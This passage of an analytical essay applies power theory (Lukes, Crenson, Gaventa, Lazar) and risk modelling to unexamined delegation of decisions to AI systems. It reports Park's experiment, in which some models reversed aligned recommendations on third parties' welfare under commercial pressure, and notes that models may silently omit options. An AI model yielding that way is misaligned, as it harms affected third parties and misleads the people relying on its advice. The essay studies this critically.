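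He then took the dilemmas in which a model had at first chosen the aligned option at least half the time, and counted how often pressure turned most of its answers against that option.

| Model | Combinations of dilemma and pressure | Recommendation reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before alignment training | 30 | 20 (67%) |
| Llama after alignment training | 57 | 5 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 60 | 15 (25%) |
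| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 | 1 (2%) |

The two Llama rows overstate the difference in resistance to pressure, because they cover different dilemmas. Before alignment training, the model favoured the aligned option in only ten of the 20 dilemmas, by an average of 58 per cent to 42, so slight pressure could reverse its recommendation. After training, it favoured that option in 19, by an average of 92 to 8. Neither commercial model reversed its recommendation on physical safety or honesty under any of the pressures tested. On the welfare of third parties, GPT-5 mini reversed its recommendation 78 per cent of the time and Claude Haiku 11 per cent.

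Park treats the added pressures as legitimate reasons to reconsider, which is debatable. The food company's near-bankruptcy is not evidence about the contamination, and a human adviser who still recommended halting production might be giving excellent advice. The results show that these models resist commercial pressure, but the models may respond more readily to new facts about the danger. The models were also small, and larger or later ones could behave differently.

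Park's experiment also doesn't measure how often a model leaves out an option. Park wrote both options into every question, so a manager reading the exchange would have seen the alternative even when the model advised against it. When a manager asks an open question such as "how should we cut costs?", the model writes the list of options and may leave one out.

His ranking task comes somewhat closer. He gave both versions of Llama eight decisions, such as setting dividends or moving a factory, and asked them to rank the claims of five groups. Before alignment training, the model put shareholders first in 69 per cent of answers and customers first in 8 per cent. Afterwards, the figures were 28 and 42 per cent. The rankings were almost as lopsided as before, so training had mainly changed which groups ranked highest.

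Park suggests that organisations could prefer to delegate the decisions they find hardest to agree on, because a model that consistently rejects one side's option spares everyone the argument. He offers no data and leaves the question open. If he is right, the losing side may never get to put its case to anyone, and its complaint becomes a latent issue. This can happen without anyone intending to silence that side, since colleagues may have consulted the model only to shorten a meeting.

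### Whose power it is

If the recruiter doesn't control which applicants she sees, either the people behind the software or the software itself may. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) says that one person has power over another if he can significantly affect her interests, her options, or her beliefs and desires. Software that only applies rules people gave it is a tool, and the power belongs to whoever put it in place. The same is true whenever its designers or the organisation that deploys it keep effective control. But if a system's behaviour comes from its own learning, and it works too fast and on too large a scale for them to control, Lazar thinks the system itself may exercise power. He doesn't mean that it is conscious or morally responsible.

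He suggests measuring power by how strongly it affects someone, how much of her life it covers and how many people it reaches. The number of people matters most for screening. An applicant rejected by one prejudiced employer can apply elsewhere, but a vendor whose scoring disadvantages her may affect her applications to many employers at the same time. Lazar similarly argues that one chief executive's choice about what counts as fair in the COMPAS reoffending scores can affect thousands of cases in many courts.

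Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, adds that a system can be a tool of its makers and exercise power itself at the same time. His example is a chatbot whose developer trains it on a list of written principles. The developer chooses the principles, but they overlap and conflict, and nobody ranks them, so the model does most of the interpreting each time it refuses a request. In a footnote, Lazar observes that one company may design a system and another deploy it, so the two companies may exercise power in different ways.

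That essay is mainly about intermediaries, systems through which people deal with one another, such as search engines and social networks. Lazar explicitly leaves out software that only analyses a case for an official, including the risk scores that judges use for bail. A hiring platform fits his description much better, because the applicant and the employer meet through it.

Lazar's account is weak where it claims that a system exercises power when its makers can't foresee or control what it decides. A lottery for school places also has unforeseeable results and changes children's lives, but few people would say that the lottery has power over them. The power belongs to whoever chose to hold the lottery. Lazar's other condition, that the holder of power must be able to act otherwise, is meant to exclude such cases, but it isn't obvious how to apply it to a model that ranks job applications.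 Makers can also have a good deal of control over a system's overall results without being able to predict individual ones. A vendor may not know which applicant its model will reject, but it can measure how often the model rejects people over 40, and retrain or withdraw the model if it dislikes the result.

For screening, it therefore seems more useful to divide power by what each party could have changed. The vendor could have changed how the model scores people. The employer could have passed 60 applicants instead of 20, read a sample of the rejected ones, or not used the filter at all. The recruiter could have picked a different person from the 20. The system's share is the order of particular applicants, which none of the three chose.

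The vendor and the employer can both hold this power without either using it. An employer may assume that the vendor has tested the filter for age bias, while the vendor assumes that each employer checks its own results. The filter then runs for years with a cut-off that either could have changed in an afternoon.

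## Questions about delegation that nobody raises

If a vendor and an employer each leave responsibility for a hiring filter to the other, they may never ask whether software should reject applicants at all. Such silence is hard to interpret because something may have discouraged people from asking, or they may not have cared. Political scientists faced the same problem when studying towns that tolerated air pollution, and their methods apply fairly well to offices.

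### Two steel towns

The neighbouring cities of Gary and East Chicago, Indiana, had similar populations and equally polluted air, but East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949 and Gary waited until 1962. The political scientist Matthew Crenson tried to explain the difference in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which Lukes treats as a model for studying an issue that never arose.

US Steel had built Gary, and the city owed its prosperity to that one company, whereas East Chicago had several steel companies. Gary also had a strong party organisation, which East Chicago lacked when it passed its pollution law. Party machines offer specific benefits to particular people, but clean air benefits everybody. The cost of cleaning it falls on a few companies with good reason to object.

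In Crenson's account, people in Gary expected US Steel to oppose them, and for years the company's reputation alone was enough to keep air pollution from coming up as an issue. When activists did raise it, the company avoided taking a position. One activist remembered executives who would agree that air pollution was terrible and then do nothing either way. He thought an open fight might have achieved something. The issue eventually emerged largely because the state or federal government threatened to act, and US Steel influenced the resulting law without taking any action on it.

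Crenson then tested the explanation using interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power or stayed silent about pollution. A strong political party usually made the issue less likely to grow. Where industry was thought powerful, however, a strong party made the issue more likely to grow, apparently because the party could use it to bargain for influence with industry.

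### What a reputation can explain

The evidence from the 51 cities is weaker than the story of the two towns. In a note, Lukes reports that most of Crenson's correlations were between 0.20 and 0.40, and the highest was 0.61. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation between cities. Lukes concludes that the data support Crenson's hypotheses only weakly.

A company's reputation for power may also not explain why residents stay silent. In a town with one big employer, everyone will consider the company powerful, but many residents would also lose their jobs if the plant closed. They might keep quiet about smoke because they have weighed it against their wages, whatever they think of the company's influence at city hall. Lukes says that people would obviously rather not be poisoned, but he twice adds the condition that clean air must not mean unemployment. In Gary, the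 risk of unemployment was probably what worried people most.

Another critic, Kenneth Newton, objected that asking about reputations draws attention to the motives of industrialists and politicians. Some forms of city government may just be bad at handling air pollution, and interviews about who is powerful would not reveal that.

It is also possible that US Steel was lucky. *Power and Luck* (2012) discusses the political philosopher Brian Barry's distinction between the two. An actor's power is its ability to change an outcome in the direction it wants, and its luck depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose that seven out of ten towns like Gary would leave their smoke unregulated even if the steel company had no influence over them, and that nine out of ten do so when it has. The company gets its way in nine towns, but its power changed the outcome in only two. East Chicago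 matters so much to Crenson's argument because it suggests what Gary might have done without US Steel's influence, though a single city is weak evidence.

A vendor whose default nobody changes may be lucky in the same sense. In the search experiment, some users chose Google again when asked, and Google needed very little power to keep them.

### A valley that had stopped complaining

John Gaventa, who studied with Lukes at Oxford, used history for the comparison that Crenson had made with a neighbouring town. *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) is about a poor coal-mining valley in the Appalachian mountains, where a British-owned company held most of the land. People there had many grievances but seldom voiced them. Gaventa traced this quiescence through decades of lost conflicts. He argued that people who expect to lose again stop trying, and that after a while nobody has to enforce their silence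 because they have come to see themselves as powerless. When local groups formed in the 1970s and the balance of power shifted a little, some residents did challenge the company.

It helps to put the reasons for silence in one expression. A person who has thought of a complaint will make it if

p × b > c

where b is what winning would be worth to her, p is the chance she gives it of succeeding, and c is what she expects complaining to cost her. Suppose one clerk at the expenses company would value getting the small claims back at 100, and another would value it at 4. Both expect an awkward conversation that costs them 5, and both put the chance of success at 2 per cent. Neither says anything, and a visitor couldn't tell them apart. If the chance rose to 10 per cent the first clerk would speak. The second would stay quiet even if she were certain to win.

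US Steel's reputation and repeated defeat in Gaventa's valley both lowered p and may have raised c. Power that shapes what people want changes b. Opening a forum, such as a meeting where clerks can raise anything, mostly affects p and c, so what people say there is some evidence of what they already wanted. An obvious objection, which also applies to Gaventa's evidence from the 1970s, is that an organiser who calls a meeting may also persuade people that they have a grievance.

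### Looking for suppressed questions in an office

To show that something kept a question off the agenda, a researcher would want a comparable place where people did raise it, and signs of a grievance from before anyone campaigned about it. She would also need to identify a mechanism that could have deterred the people who stayed silent, and to have a record of what they did once they had somewhere to speak.

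Suppose the expenses company has two branches with the same software. Staff in Leeds can put any change to the software on the agenda of a monthly meeting, while in Bristol only directors can request changes. After a year, the Leeds staff have asked twice whether the model should approve claims, and Bristol hasn't asked at all. The researcher would search Bristol's old helpdesk messages for complaints about the model, then see what happened if Bristol started holding the same meeting. If the messages contained no complaints and nobody raised the subject at the new meeting, the Bristol clerks were probably content or hadn't thought about it.

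The comparison can fail even when the rule does suppress complaints. Lukes points out that an outcome may have two causes, each sufficient by itself, so that removing only one changes nothing. If Bristol's staff are too busy to attend a meeting, they won't raise the question even when they are allowed to. The researcher might then wrongly conclude that the old rule had no effect.

Evidence about AI so far covers only parts of this design. Some of the city employees whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed objected to AI features that vendors wouldn't let them refuse. The interviews establish a grievance and an obstacle, but the study did not compare those cities with similar ones whose vendors allowed refusal. Yan's experiment is a little like opening a forum. When people had to write rules for an AI agent, they asked for a say over most kinds of action. In the search experiment, people who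 were asked mostly confirmed what they already had. People who stay silent about a setting can therefore hold quite different views, so a researcher has to ask about each delegation separately.

### Ethics statements that begin after the decision

Published documents are easier to study than what goes unsaid in an office. Greene, Hoffmann and Stark (2019), in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, examined seven prominent statements on AI ethics issued between December 2015 and May 2018. The statements came from bodies as different as OpenAI, the human rights groups behind the Toronto Declaration and the ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers. The lead author marked themes in each statement as they emerged, and the other two reviewed the results and looked for differences.

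The statements treated AI as inevitable and as something experts should design well. They discussed bias, transparency and accountability at length, but hardly considered whether a system should exist at all. The Toronto Declaration came closest, in a sentence saying that companies "should consider not deploying" a system whose risk of violating rights was too high or impossible to reduce. The Partnership on AI, a body founded by large technology companies, did promise to oppose uses that would violate human rights or international conventions. The Montreal Declaration asked whether a machine should be allowed to run an abattoir, but its principles were about designing AI to do good.

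Greene and colleagues similarly found that the statements scrutinised what designers did, but almost never the business decisions that determined what designers were asked to build. The statements also separated the experts who create AI from everyone else, who is subject to it.

The omission may be suppression, or the drafters may just have written about what they knew. There is good evidence of a grievance. When companies promised to make face recognition work better on dark skin, the technologist Nabil Hassein asked who would benefit if machines could reliably identify Black people. He was questioning whether to build the system, which the companies' promise of better accuracy did not address. Meanwhile, some technology workers were campaigning against building software for war or for detaining immigrants.

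There is less evidence about why the statements leave out the question of whether to build AI. Greene and colleagues say that they had no access to the decisions about whom to invite, and they only speculate that relying on technical and legal experts shut out critics of business. They also had no comparison group, such as statements by bodies without industry members. The Toronto Declaration, which human rights groups drafted, went furthest towards refusal, which fits their explanation, but it is only one document. A statement about how to build AI well may also leave out whether to build it because that question is outside its scope.

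A document is a poor guide to what people will discuss later. The announcement of Axon's ethics board left out the question of whether police body cameras should have face recognition at all, but the board gave people a place to ask it. In 2019 its members advised against adding the technology, and Axon agreed not to do so for the time being, even though the board had no veto and the chief executive had said it would be naive to deny the technology to the police.

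### "It's coming anyway"

A claim that AI is inevitable can keep people from objecting even when nobody has threatened them. It lowers p in the expression above. A clerk who believes that every company will soon use software to approve expenses has little reason to spend an afternoon arguing against it, however much she would like to keep the job.

The claim may also be true in a particular case. Kulveit and colleagues describe firms that hand tasks to AI because their competitors have done so, and a firm in that position may have no good alternative. Someone who keeps quiet because resistance is futile has judged her situation correctly. But the claim is usually about AI in general, not the specific task being delegated. Even if AI spreads through every industry, it doesn't follow that a given company must let a model approve claims, or must do so without a clerk reading a sample.

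Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, argue that even the broad shift to asking AI for advice is not inevitable. They describe it as uneven across ages, professions and countries. They cite older research on automation that found people relying on machines too much in some settings and too little in others, and sometimes abandoning a system after they saw it make a mistake. Their paper proposes a research programme and has no new data, so it can't show which of these patterns will prevail, but it does weaken the assumption that using a system leads to deferring to it.

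A person who relies on a doctor or lawyer can contest the advice, and the profession can discipline its members. A chatbot has no professional duty, and its users may have no obvious person to complain to. If finding the right department takes a week, some questions about delegation will go unasked even though nobody would have minded hearing them.

### Five reasons for doing nothing

The people in charge can also stay silent, and their reasons differ from those of people who might complain. *Inaction and Public Policy* (McConnell and 't Hart, 2019) sorts these reasons into five types. The paper is about governments, but the types fit a finance director well enough.

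| Type of inaction | Why nothing happens | At the expenses company |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated | She judges that waiting is better | She knows about the automatic approvals and puts off a decision until the audit |
| Ideological | She thinks it isn't her place to interfere | She believes that managers should leave software to the software team |
| Imposed | Others leave her no room to act | She wants the clerk's review back, but the board refuses |
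| Reluctant | She lacks the means | She would like a review, but has no staff to carry one out |
| Inadvertent | She doesn't notice the problem | Nobody has told her that the model approves anything |

Calculated inaction is a decision, and ideological inaction often is too, even though nothing changes as a result. The director in the last row has made no decision. Reluctant inaction is harder to classify, because a busy person may have decided that other things matter more, or may never have compared them. One practical test is to give the person an hour and a short paper on the subject. If lack of time was the problem, they will probably deal with the issue.

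The typology classifies why someone who could act does not, whereas Bachrach and Baratz were concerned with people whose complaints don't reach that person. Suppose clerks have complained for months that the model approves duplicate receipts, and their supervisor has told them to stop because only directors may ask for changes. The director has heard nothing about it. Her inaction is inadvertent, but a non-decision has still suppressed the clerks' complaint. An investigator who interviewed only the director would conclude that the inaction was entirely inadvertent.

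This seems likely to be common with AI, since the people who work with a system often know more about its mistakes than the person who approved it. That is a reason to start an inquiry with the clerks and work upwards.

### Whether an outsider can know what people want

Grievances can leave traces in old messages, but Lukes's third kind of power shapes people's wants so that they have no grievances to record. Anyone who claims that a contented clerk is under such power has to say that her real interests differ from what she wants. Lukes and the political scientist Clarissa Hayward recall in their dialogue *Nobody to Shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes 2012) that critics have called this unempirical, paternalistic and covertly Marxist.

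Lukes accepts the burden of proof. He argues that any claim about power, including Dahl's, implies that people would have acted differently if no one had exercised power over them. In an open conflict, researchers can tell what people would have done, because each side has said what it wants. Where there is no conflict, researchers have to find indirect evidence of what people would have done and of how someone prevented them from doing it.

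One place to look is a moment when control relaxes. Lukes mentions how Czechs reacted in 1968, when the communist government loosened its grip. Another is how people respond to chances to escape a low position in ordinary times. In India, low castes that grew richer often adopted the customs of the Brahmins, although the caste system in theory forbade this, and some of them rose within a generation or two. This counts against the impression many outsiders had that everybody accepted the hierarchy, including the people at the bottom. A critic could say that trying to rise within a hierarchy shows acceptance of it, so Lukes puts more weight on those who left. In 1956 the lawyer and politician B. R. Ambedkar led a mass conversion to Buddhism, which proclaimed equality, among people whom Hindus treated as untouchable.

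Lukes concedes that evidence of this kind is never conclusive. It also works best in extreme cases. Hardly anyone disputes that people have an interest in not breathing poison or not being untouchable, but it is much less obvious that a clerk has a real interest in reading taxi receipts.

For ordinary cases, a definition that Lukes quotes from the political theorist William Connolly is more useful. One policy is more in someone's interest than another if, after experiencing the results of both, she would choose its results for herself. This replaces the outsider's opinion with her own, informed by experience. The search experiment came close to Connolly's test with its paid trial of Bing.

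The test is less reliable when the trial itself changes what a person wants, as may have happened to some people who stayed with Bing. The result may then depend on the order and length of the trials. A clerk who has spent two years approving claims from a model's summary might sincerely prefer that arrangement, partly because she has forgotten how to do the work without it. Asking her before and after the switch would show whether her view had changed, but not which answer to believe.

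For most questions about delegation, though, an investigator only needs to find out whether contented people know about the delegation and whether they would still accept it if objecting were easy. The investigator doesn't have to know their real interests or claim that they are mistaken. An investigator who checks both and finds that clerks understand the system and like it should probably believe them.

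### Power with nobody behind it

Hayward and Lukes both reject the idea that power requires intention, but they disagree about whether to speak of power when no one intended to silence a question. Their example is housing in older American cities, where poor and Black residents have trouble finding decent homes. A landlord who turns Black tenants away clearly has power over them. On Lukes's view, a middle-class family that moves to a suburb does not have power over those who stay, even though thousands of such moves shrink the city's tax base and leave them worse off. He calls people powerful only if they could have acted otherwise and made a difference, so that others can hold them responsible.

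Hayward thinks this directs attention to the wrong place. Suburban flight followed from public choices about roads, taxes and local government, so people can change the conditions that produced it even if no individual is to blame. She wants to analyse such constraints as power too. Drawing on the philosopher Iris Young, she argues that everyone who helps sustain them shares a political responsibility to change them.

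Lukes replies that people can study and fix a structure without calling it powerful, and that calling it powerful makes it easier for officials to blame the system. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, federal officials said that the constitution gave state and local authorities the job of responding first. Warren Evans, a sheriff in Michigan, saw on television that people were dying and sent help without waiting for a formal request. His example suggests that the rules didn't bind other officials as tightly as they believed.

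Cities' purchasing rules are a good test of the two views. The spending limit on small purchases let free chatbots escape review, though nobody designed it to do that. Hayward would count the limit among the effects of power and ask how it works and whom it harms. Lukes would ask who could have changed it. One city sent every purchase through central review, so someone in the other cities presumably could have done the same.

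Lukes and Hayward are closer than they first appear. In the dialogue Lukes grants that people who could help to remedy a problem are responsible, and to that extent powerful, even if they did nothing to cause it. A procurement director who learns about the chatbots therefore has power over the matter from then on. Lukes's description becomes more useful once somebody knows, but before that Hayward's seems better, because it explains how the question went unasked without needing a culprit.

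### A right to put the question

Some laws try to ensure that the question comes up even if nobody is brave enough to ask it. Germany's Works Constitution Act requires employers to tell the works council, which employees elect, about plans for new working procedures in good time and to discuss them with it. Since 2021 the Act has explicitly mentioned the use of AI. If the council has to assess an AI system, the law treats hiring an expert as necessary, so the employer can't just argue that advice would be a waste of money.

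In the earlier expression, this lowers c, since the clerk no longer has to start an argument with her boss, and it probably raises p. But the duty applies to the employer's plans. When a vendor switches on a function in an update, the employer may not have planned anything and may not know there is something to tell the council. A contract that required the vendor to announce every new function that makes or approves decisions would partly solve this problem.

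### When everyone is arguing about AI

In 2026 it would be hard to argue that anyone had kept AI off the agenda. Employees of AI companies wrote public letters about the pace of development, legislators took up the subject, and the heads of rival laboratories openly disagreed about it. The general question of how fast AI should advance had become an issue in Bachrach and Baratz's full sense of the word.

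That disproves the broadest version of the thesis, that society drifts into handing authority to machines because nobody thinks to object. A narrower version still holds, because a programmer could have followed the public argument closely all summer and still missed the new default in Claude Code, which meant she no longer approved risky commands herself.

An argument about pace might even draw attention away from cases like hers. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) claims that institutions will attend to vivid crises and neglect slow structural change until people have lost the ability to contest what AI systems decide. The slow problems are neglected without anyone suppressing them, because they are dull and technically opaque. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity declines beyond recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35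 if there are procedures for contesting decisions. Those figures come from equations about an imagined future, not from measurements. The proposed mechanism is still plausible, and some of Crenson's evidence resembles it. In the cities he studied, dirty air got less attention where people were preoccupied with business and industrial development.

However, Crenson also found that a town that took up one issue affecting everybody, such as a shared public good, was more likely to take up another such issue. The pace of AI also affects everybody, so his evidence suggests that a loud public argument about it could make a clerk more likely to ask about the expenses model, especially if she now thinks someone will listen. Gary's own silence ended largely because higher levels of government had begun to threaten action.

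Researchers could check which effect is stronger without guessing at anybody's real interests, because councils, company boards and works councils keep minutes. They could count how often these bodies discussed a named AI system taking over a named task in 2024 and in 2026, and compare places where the public argument was prominent with places where it wasn't. If the general argument helps, the minutes should contain more questions about particular delegations. If it crowds those questions out, the minutes should mention AI more often but contain no more discussion than before of who approves what.

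## Whether a non-decision can be counted as an event

A researcher can use minutes to count the questions people raised at a meeting, but not the questions nobody raised. Risk models have the same difficulty, because most of them consist of events that either happen or don't, each with a probability. To include delegation without a decision in such a model, the modeller has to specify when it happened and on how many occasions it could have happened.

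### Observing the process instead

In 1963 Bachrach and Baratz anticipated the objection that a nondecision is by definition a nonevent, so nobody can observe it and the concept is useless for research. They replied that a researcher can observe both the latent issue and the mobilization of bias, and can therefore study how that bias affects the issue. At the expenses company, she would look for the clerks' messages about duplicate receipts, find the rule that only directors may request changes, and trace how the rule kept the messages from going further.

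She would also need to know why the clerks gave up. Bachrach and Baratz expected critics to call this mind-reading, and answered that courts infer intent from behaviour all the time. Visible events often need the same kind of inference. In one of their examples, a sentry points his gun at a man in uniform and orders him to halt, and the man halts. On their definition, the sentry exercised power if the man halted because he was afraid of the gun, but not if he was a soldier who halted because he believed in obeying sentries, even though the two encounters would look identical on film.

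This is a good answer for explaining events, but it doesn't help much with counting them. An observer who doesn't know why the man halted still knows that he halted, and when.

Bachrach and Baratz also expected that when a suppressed issue is raised openly, its opponents will use the rules against it directly and consciously. For example, a supervisor who has never had to stop a complaint must now write an email refusing one. Suppression is therefore easiest to date once it has begun to fail, and a company that counted refusals might see the number rise just as its clerks were becoming better able to raise complaints.

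### Whether anything could refute the theory

In *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power* (1968), the political scientist Richard Merelman called Bachrach, Baratz and their allies "neo-elitists" and invoked Karl Popper's requirement that a theory be open to refutation. If an open fight is evidence of power and silence is evidence of greater power, no town could count against the theory. Merelman also noted that even in Springdale, the small town whose school administrators kept quiet, a close and like-minded leadership couldn't always maintain its consensus.

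The best reply to Merelman's objection is that the 1963 version does rule something out, because a researcher who finds no grievance, open or hidden, has to presume that people agree. But Bachrach and Baratz weakened this defence in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975), where they wrote that their idea of people's interests was probably too narrow for places without dissent, and praised Crenson and Lukes for going further. Anyone who follows Lukes in studying such places has to say beforehand what would show that people really were content, or Merelman's objection applies again.

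Raymond Wolfinger's complaints in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (1971) were more practical. He wrote that nobody had done any research explicitly on nondecisions, including Bachrach and Baratz, who introduced the idea. The necessary data were hard or impossible to get, and the data researchers could collect would not support sensible conclusions about who had power. Bachrach and Baratz had themselves warned that interviews would be of little use, because people might be unaware of a nondecision, want to conceal it, or be preoccupied with having lost.

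He was scathing about their 1970 definition, under which decision-makers seemed to commit a nondecision every time they won. Their study of Baltimore counted both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces as nondecisions. It also counted the leading business association's support for racial integration, because this helped keep middle-class and militant Black residents divided. With a definition that broad, two careful researchers could count nondecisions in the same city and get very different totals.

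Wolfinger also pointed to explanations of silence that involve no suppression. The economist Mancur Olson had argued that one person's effort rarely affects whether a large group gets what it wants, so each member can sensibly do nothing. Fear of other people's reactions can silence the supposedly powerful too. In Seattle, a researcher had identified a "power structure" of big businessmen. Most of them favoured a proposed right-to-work law, which would have restricted compulsory union membership, but they were afraid to support it in public, and it failed.

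Some of this soon went out of date, because Crenson published his comparison of cities in the same year. Wolfinger's own evidence also suggests that the data are easier to obtain than he claimed. He had watched New Haven's Mayor Lee and his lieutenants at first hand, and reported that by the early 1960s the Citizens Action Commission had a reputation in the city as the mayor's creature. That reputation is directly relevant to whether the commission was too weak to oppose Lee or so strong that he never crossed it.

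His objection to the 1970 definition still seems right and is another reason to prefer the 1963 one. He may also have been right that researchers can study most of what is useful in the idea without using the word. An auditor can count missed contract reviews without a theory of power, though she might need one to explain why the company never required a review.

### Questions that ought to have come up

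In *Comment* (1971), Frederick Frey replied to Wolfinger by dividing research on non-decisions into two stages. The researcher first works out which attempts at influence she would expect to see, from either a theory or a comparison with similar places, and then looks for whatever prevented them. In *Rejoinder to Frey's “Comment”* (1971), Wolfinger credited Frey with rescuing the idea from its ideological setting and agreed that researchers who study only open conflict miss many exercises of power.

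Frey's first stage can be put into numbers. Suppose again that staff at the company's Leeds branch ask twice in a year whether the model should approve claims, while the Bristol branch never asks. If Bristol's staff are just as inclined to ask, and questions arrive independently at a steady average rate of two a year, the chance that a year passes without one is

e⁻² ≈ 0.14.

One silent branch is therefore weak evidence. Across ten branches like Bristol, the expected number of questions would be 20, and the chance of getting none would be about two in a billion. If all ten were silent, a researcher could say that roughly 20 questions were missing, although she couldn't say which clerk had failed to ask one, or on what day. Epidemiologists estimate deaths from a heatwave in much the same way, by comparing total deaths with the number expected in a normal summer, without identifying each victim.

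The estimate is only as reliable as the comparison with Leeds, where two questions in one year are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from one every four years to about seven a year. If staff at every branch have accepted the model without comment, the researcher has no branch to compare against and so can't estimate how many questions to expect.

In *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), Geoffrey Debnam thought Bachrach and Baratz had used one term for two different things. One is covert control, where somebody deliberately keeps an issue from coming up. The other is the general bias of a system, which can work against the people in charge as well as for them. He argued that ordinary research on decisions could handle anything worth studying here, and that a community's inaction concerns power if it can be shown to be intentional.

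Bachrach and Baratz accused Debnam of contradicting himself by claiming that researchers could observe non-decisions by studying decisions, while also calling them nonevents. Debnam's own distinction largely removes the contradiction. A manager who deletes an item from an agenda does so on a particular day, and the earlier draft may still exist, but if nobody proposes the item because the request form has no box for it, there is no act to find.

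Debnam also complained that Crenson had reduced 51 cities to "little more than statistical artifacts". Any search for missing questions will do this to some extent, because their absence shows up only when the researcher combines data from many places.

### How engineers count inaction

Engineers count some non-events as a matter of routine. When a backup generator at a power station doesn't start, nothing happens, but somebody knows that it should have started and when. Engineers call each occasion on which the generator has to start a demand, and calculate

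probability of failure on demand = failures ÷ demands.

Five failures in 1,000 tests give a probability of 0.005. Five failures in an unknown number of tests don't give any probability.

In reliability analysis, an error of omission is a failure to take a required action within the time allowed. If an operator must open a valve within 20 minutes of an alarm and hasn't done so after 21, she has made an error of omission. The definition depends on a required action, a person responsible for it and a time limit. Without the time limit, there would be no point at which her delay became an error.

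Analysts diagram such failures as event trees and fault trees, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains for readers who work on AI. An event tree runs forward from an initiating event, such as a loss of coolant in a reactor, and branches at each point where a safety system or an operator can succeed or fail. A fault tree runs backward from an accident to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur together, and an OR gate joins alternative causes.

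An event tree for a new default could start on the day the vendor switches the function on and tells its customers. In an invented case with 1,000 customers, 300 see the notice, 150 of them consider it, and 30 of those switch the function off.

| What the customer does | Calculation | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| Never sees the notice | 0.7 | 700 |
| Sees it but doesn't consider it | 0.3 × 0.5 | 150 |
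| Considers it and keeps the function | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 120 |
| Considers it and switches back | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 30 |

Three per cent of customers refuse, 12 per cent accept after thought and 85 per cent never consider the matter, so the vendor's records show that 97 per cent kept the function. If a better notice reached 60 per cent of customers and nothing else changed, the number who had made a choice would double from 150 to 300, but the share keeping the function would fall only to 94 per cent.

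If the 850 who never considered it had the same tastes as those who did, 170 of them would have switched back. The true number is probably lower, because people who stop to think about a notice tend to be the ones who care.

The corresponding fault tree starts from the result that the function runs for a year without anybody at the company considering it. This happens if the vendor has switched the function on, the administrator hasn't considered the notice, and the company hasn't dealt with the function in an annual contract review. The company may hold no review, or may overlook the function in the review it holds. Suppose that half of companies hold no review, and that 60 per cent of those that do hold one overlook the function. The probability that the function isn't dealt with in a review is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The probability that the administrator hasn't considered the notice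 is 0.85, so once the vendor has switched the function on, the probability of the result is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, provided that the two failures are independent. They probably aren't if the same administrator is responsible for both the notice and the review.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) combines both kinds of analysis in a method for assessing AI systems. Where events depend on one another, it recommends Bayesian networks, diagrams that show how the probability of one event changes with others. Existing methods can therefore account for inaction, even at several connected points, but the analyst still has to specify which inaction matters.

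### Too many omissions

In the notice example, 970 customers did not switch back, 850 did not consider the notice and 700 did not see it. In a reactor, written procedures would determine which of these omissions was the error, but customers have no such procedures. They weren't obliged to switch back, since automatic approval may suit a company, so at most they were obliged to consider the notice. If they weren't obliged to do even that, the 85 per cent who didn't consider it are evidence of how customers behave, not an error rate.

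Philosophers face this problem when they ask whether omissions can be causes. Helen Beebee, in *Causing and Nothingness* (2004), describes a woman who usually waters her neighbour's orchids but stops, and the orchids die. They would have lived if she had watered them, but also if anyone else had. If an omission is a cause whenever the missing act would have prevented the result, then everyone who could have watered the orchids caused their death, not only the woman whose failure we would naturally call the cause.

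Most people pick out the woman as the cause of the plant's death because they expected her, and not the others, to water it. Beebee thinks that what caused a plant to die shouldn't depend on anybody's expectations. She concludes that omissions aren't causes, though mentioning one can still help to explain what happened. Sarah McGrath, in *Causation by Omission* (2005), accepts that causation depends on norms. On her view, an omission causes a result if the missing act would have been the normal way to prevent it, and what is normal depends on such things as promises and what a device is designed to do.

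It hardly matters for a risk model which philosopher is right. At the expenses company, the function would have been turned off if the administrator, the finance director, the auditor or even an intern had acted. It would be absurd to count every one of their omissions. Both philosophers agree that people ordinarily use a norm to choose among omissions, and an analyst has to do the same, whether she regards the ones she chooses as causes or only as explanations.

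The number of non-decisions counted then depends on the norm. A company that requires its administrators to review every new function within a month might miss four reviews in a year, while a company with no such rule can't miss any. A table of missed reviews would make the second company look better, even though it is less careful. Using common practice as the norm doesn't fix this, because if no administrator anywhere reads the notices about new functions, not reading them is normal and doesn't count as a miss. The mobilization of bias can thus influence the statistics as well as the agenda, since the people who decide what needs a review also decide what can be counted as a missed review.

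A researcher can avoid this problem by applying one standard to every organisation, whatever its own rules require. She might ask whether someone with authority over the task recorded a yes or no within 30 days of an AI function starting to approve things. She should say that the standard is her own. Debnam similarly advised that the observer has to choose, using stated criteria, which effects of power are significant enough to study.

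### A test for what can be counted

An analyst can count a non-decision as an event if they can identify the occasion, who should have decided, what that person had to do and by when, and how many such occasions there were. That total has to include the occasions on which somebody did decide.

| Case | Occasion | Who should have decided | What counts as the event | Out of how many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
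| A vendor changes a default | The day the change takes effect | The vendor, which did decide | The change itself | All updates the vendor ships |
| A customer is silent after a notice | The end of the notice period | The administrator | No recorded answer by that date | All notices delivered |
| A contract renews without review | The renewal date | Whoever can renew or cancel | Nobody examines the functions added since last time | All renewals |
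| Nobody raises the question | None | Anybody or nobody | Nothing that can be dated | Unknown |

A default change can easily be counted as an event because it is an act. Anthropic's change to Claude Code, for instance, has dates in August and September 2026. But a list of default changes records only what vendors did. A single change can produce no unchosen delegations or a hundred thousand, depending on how many customers had already switched the function on themselves and how many considered the notice.

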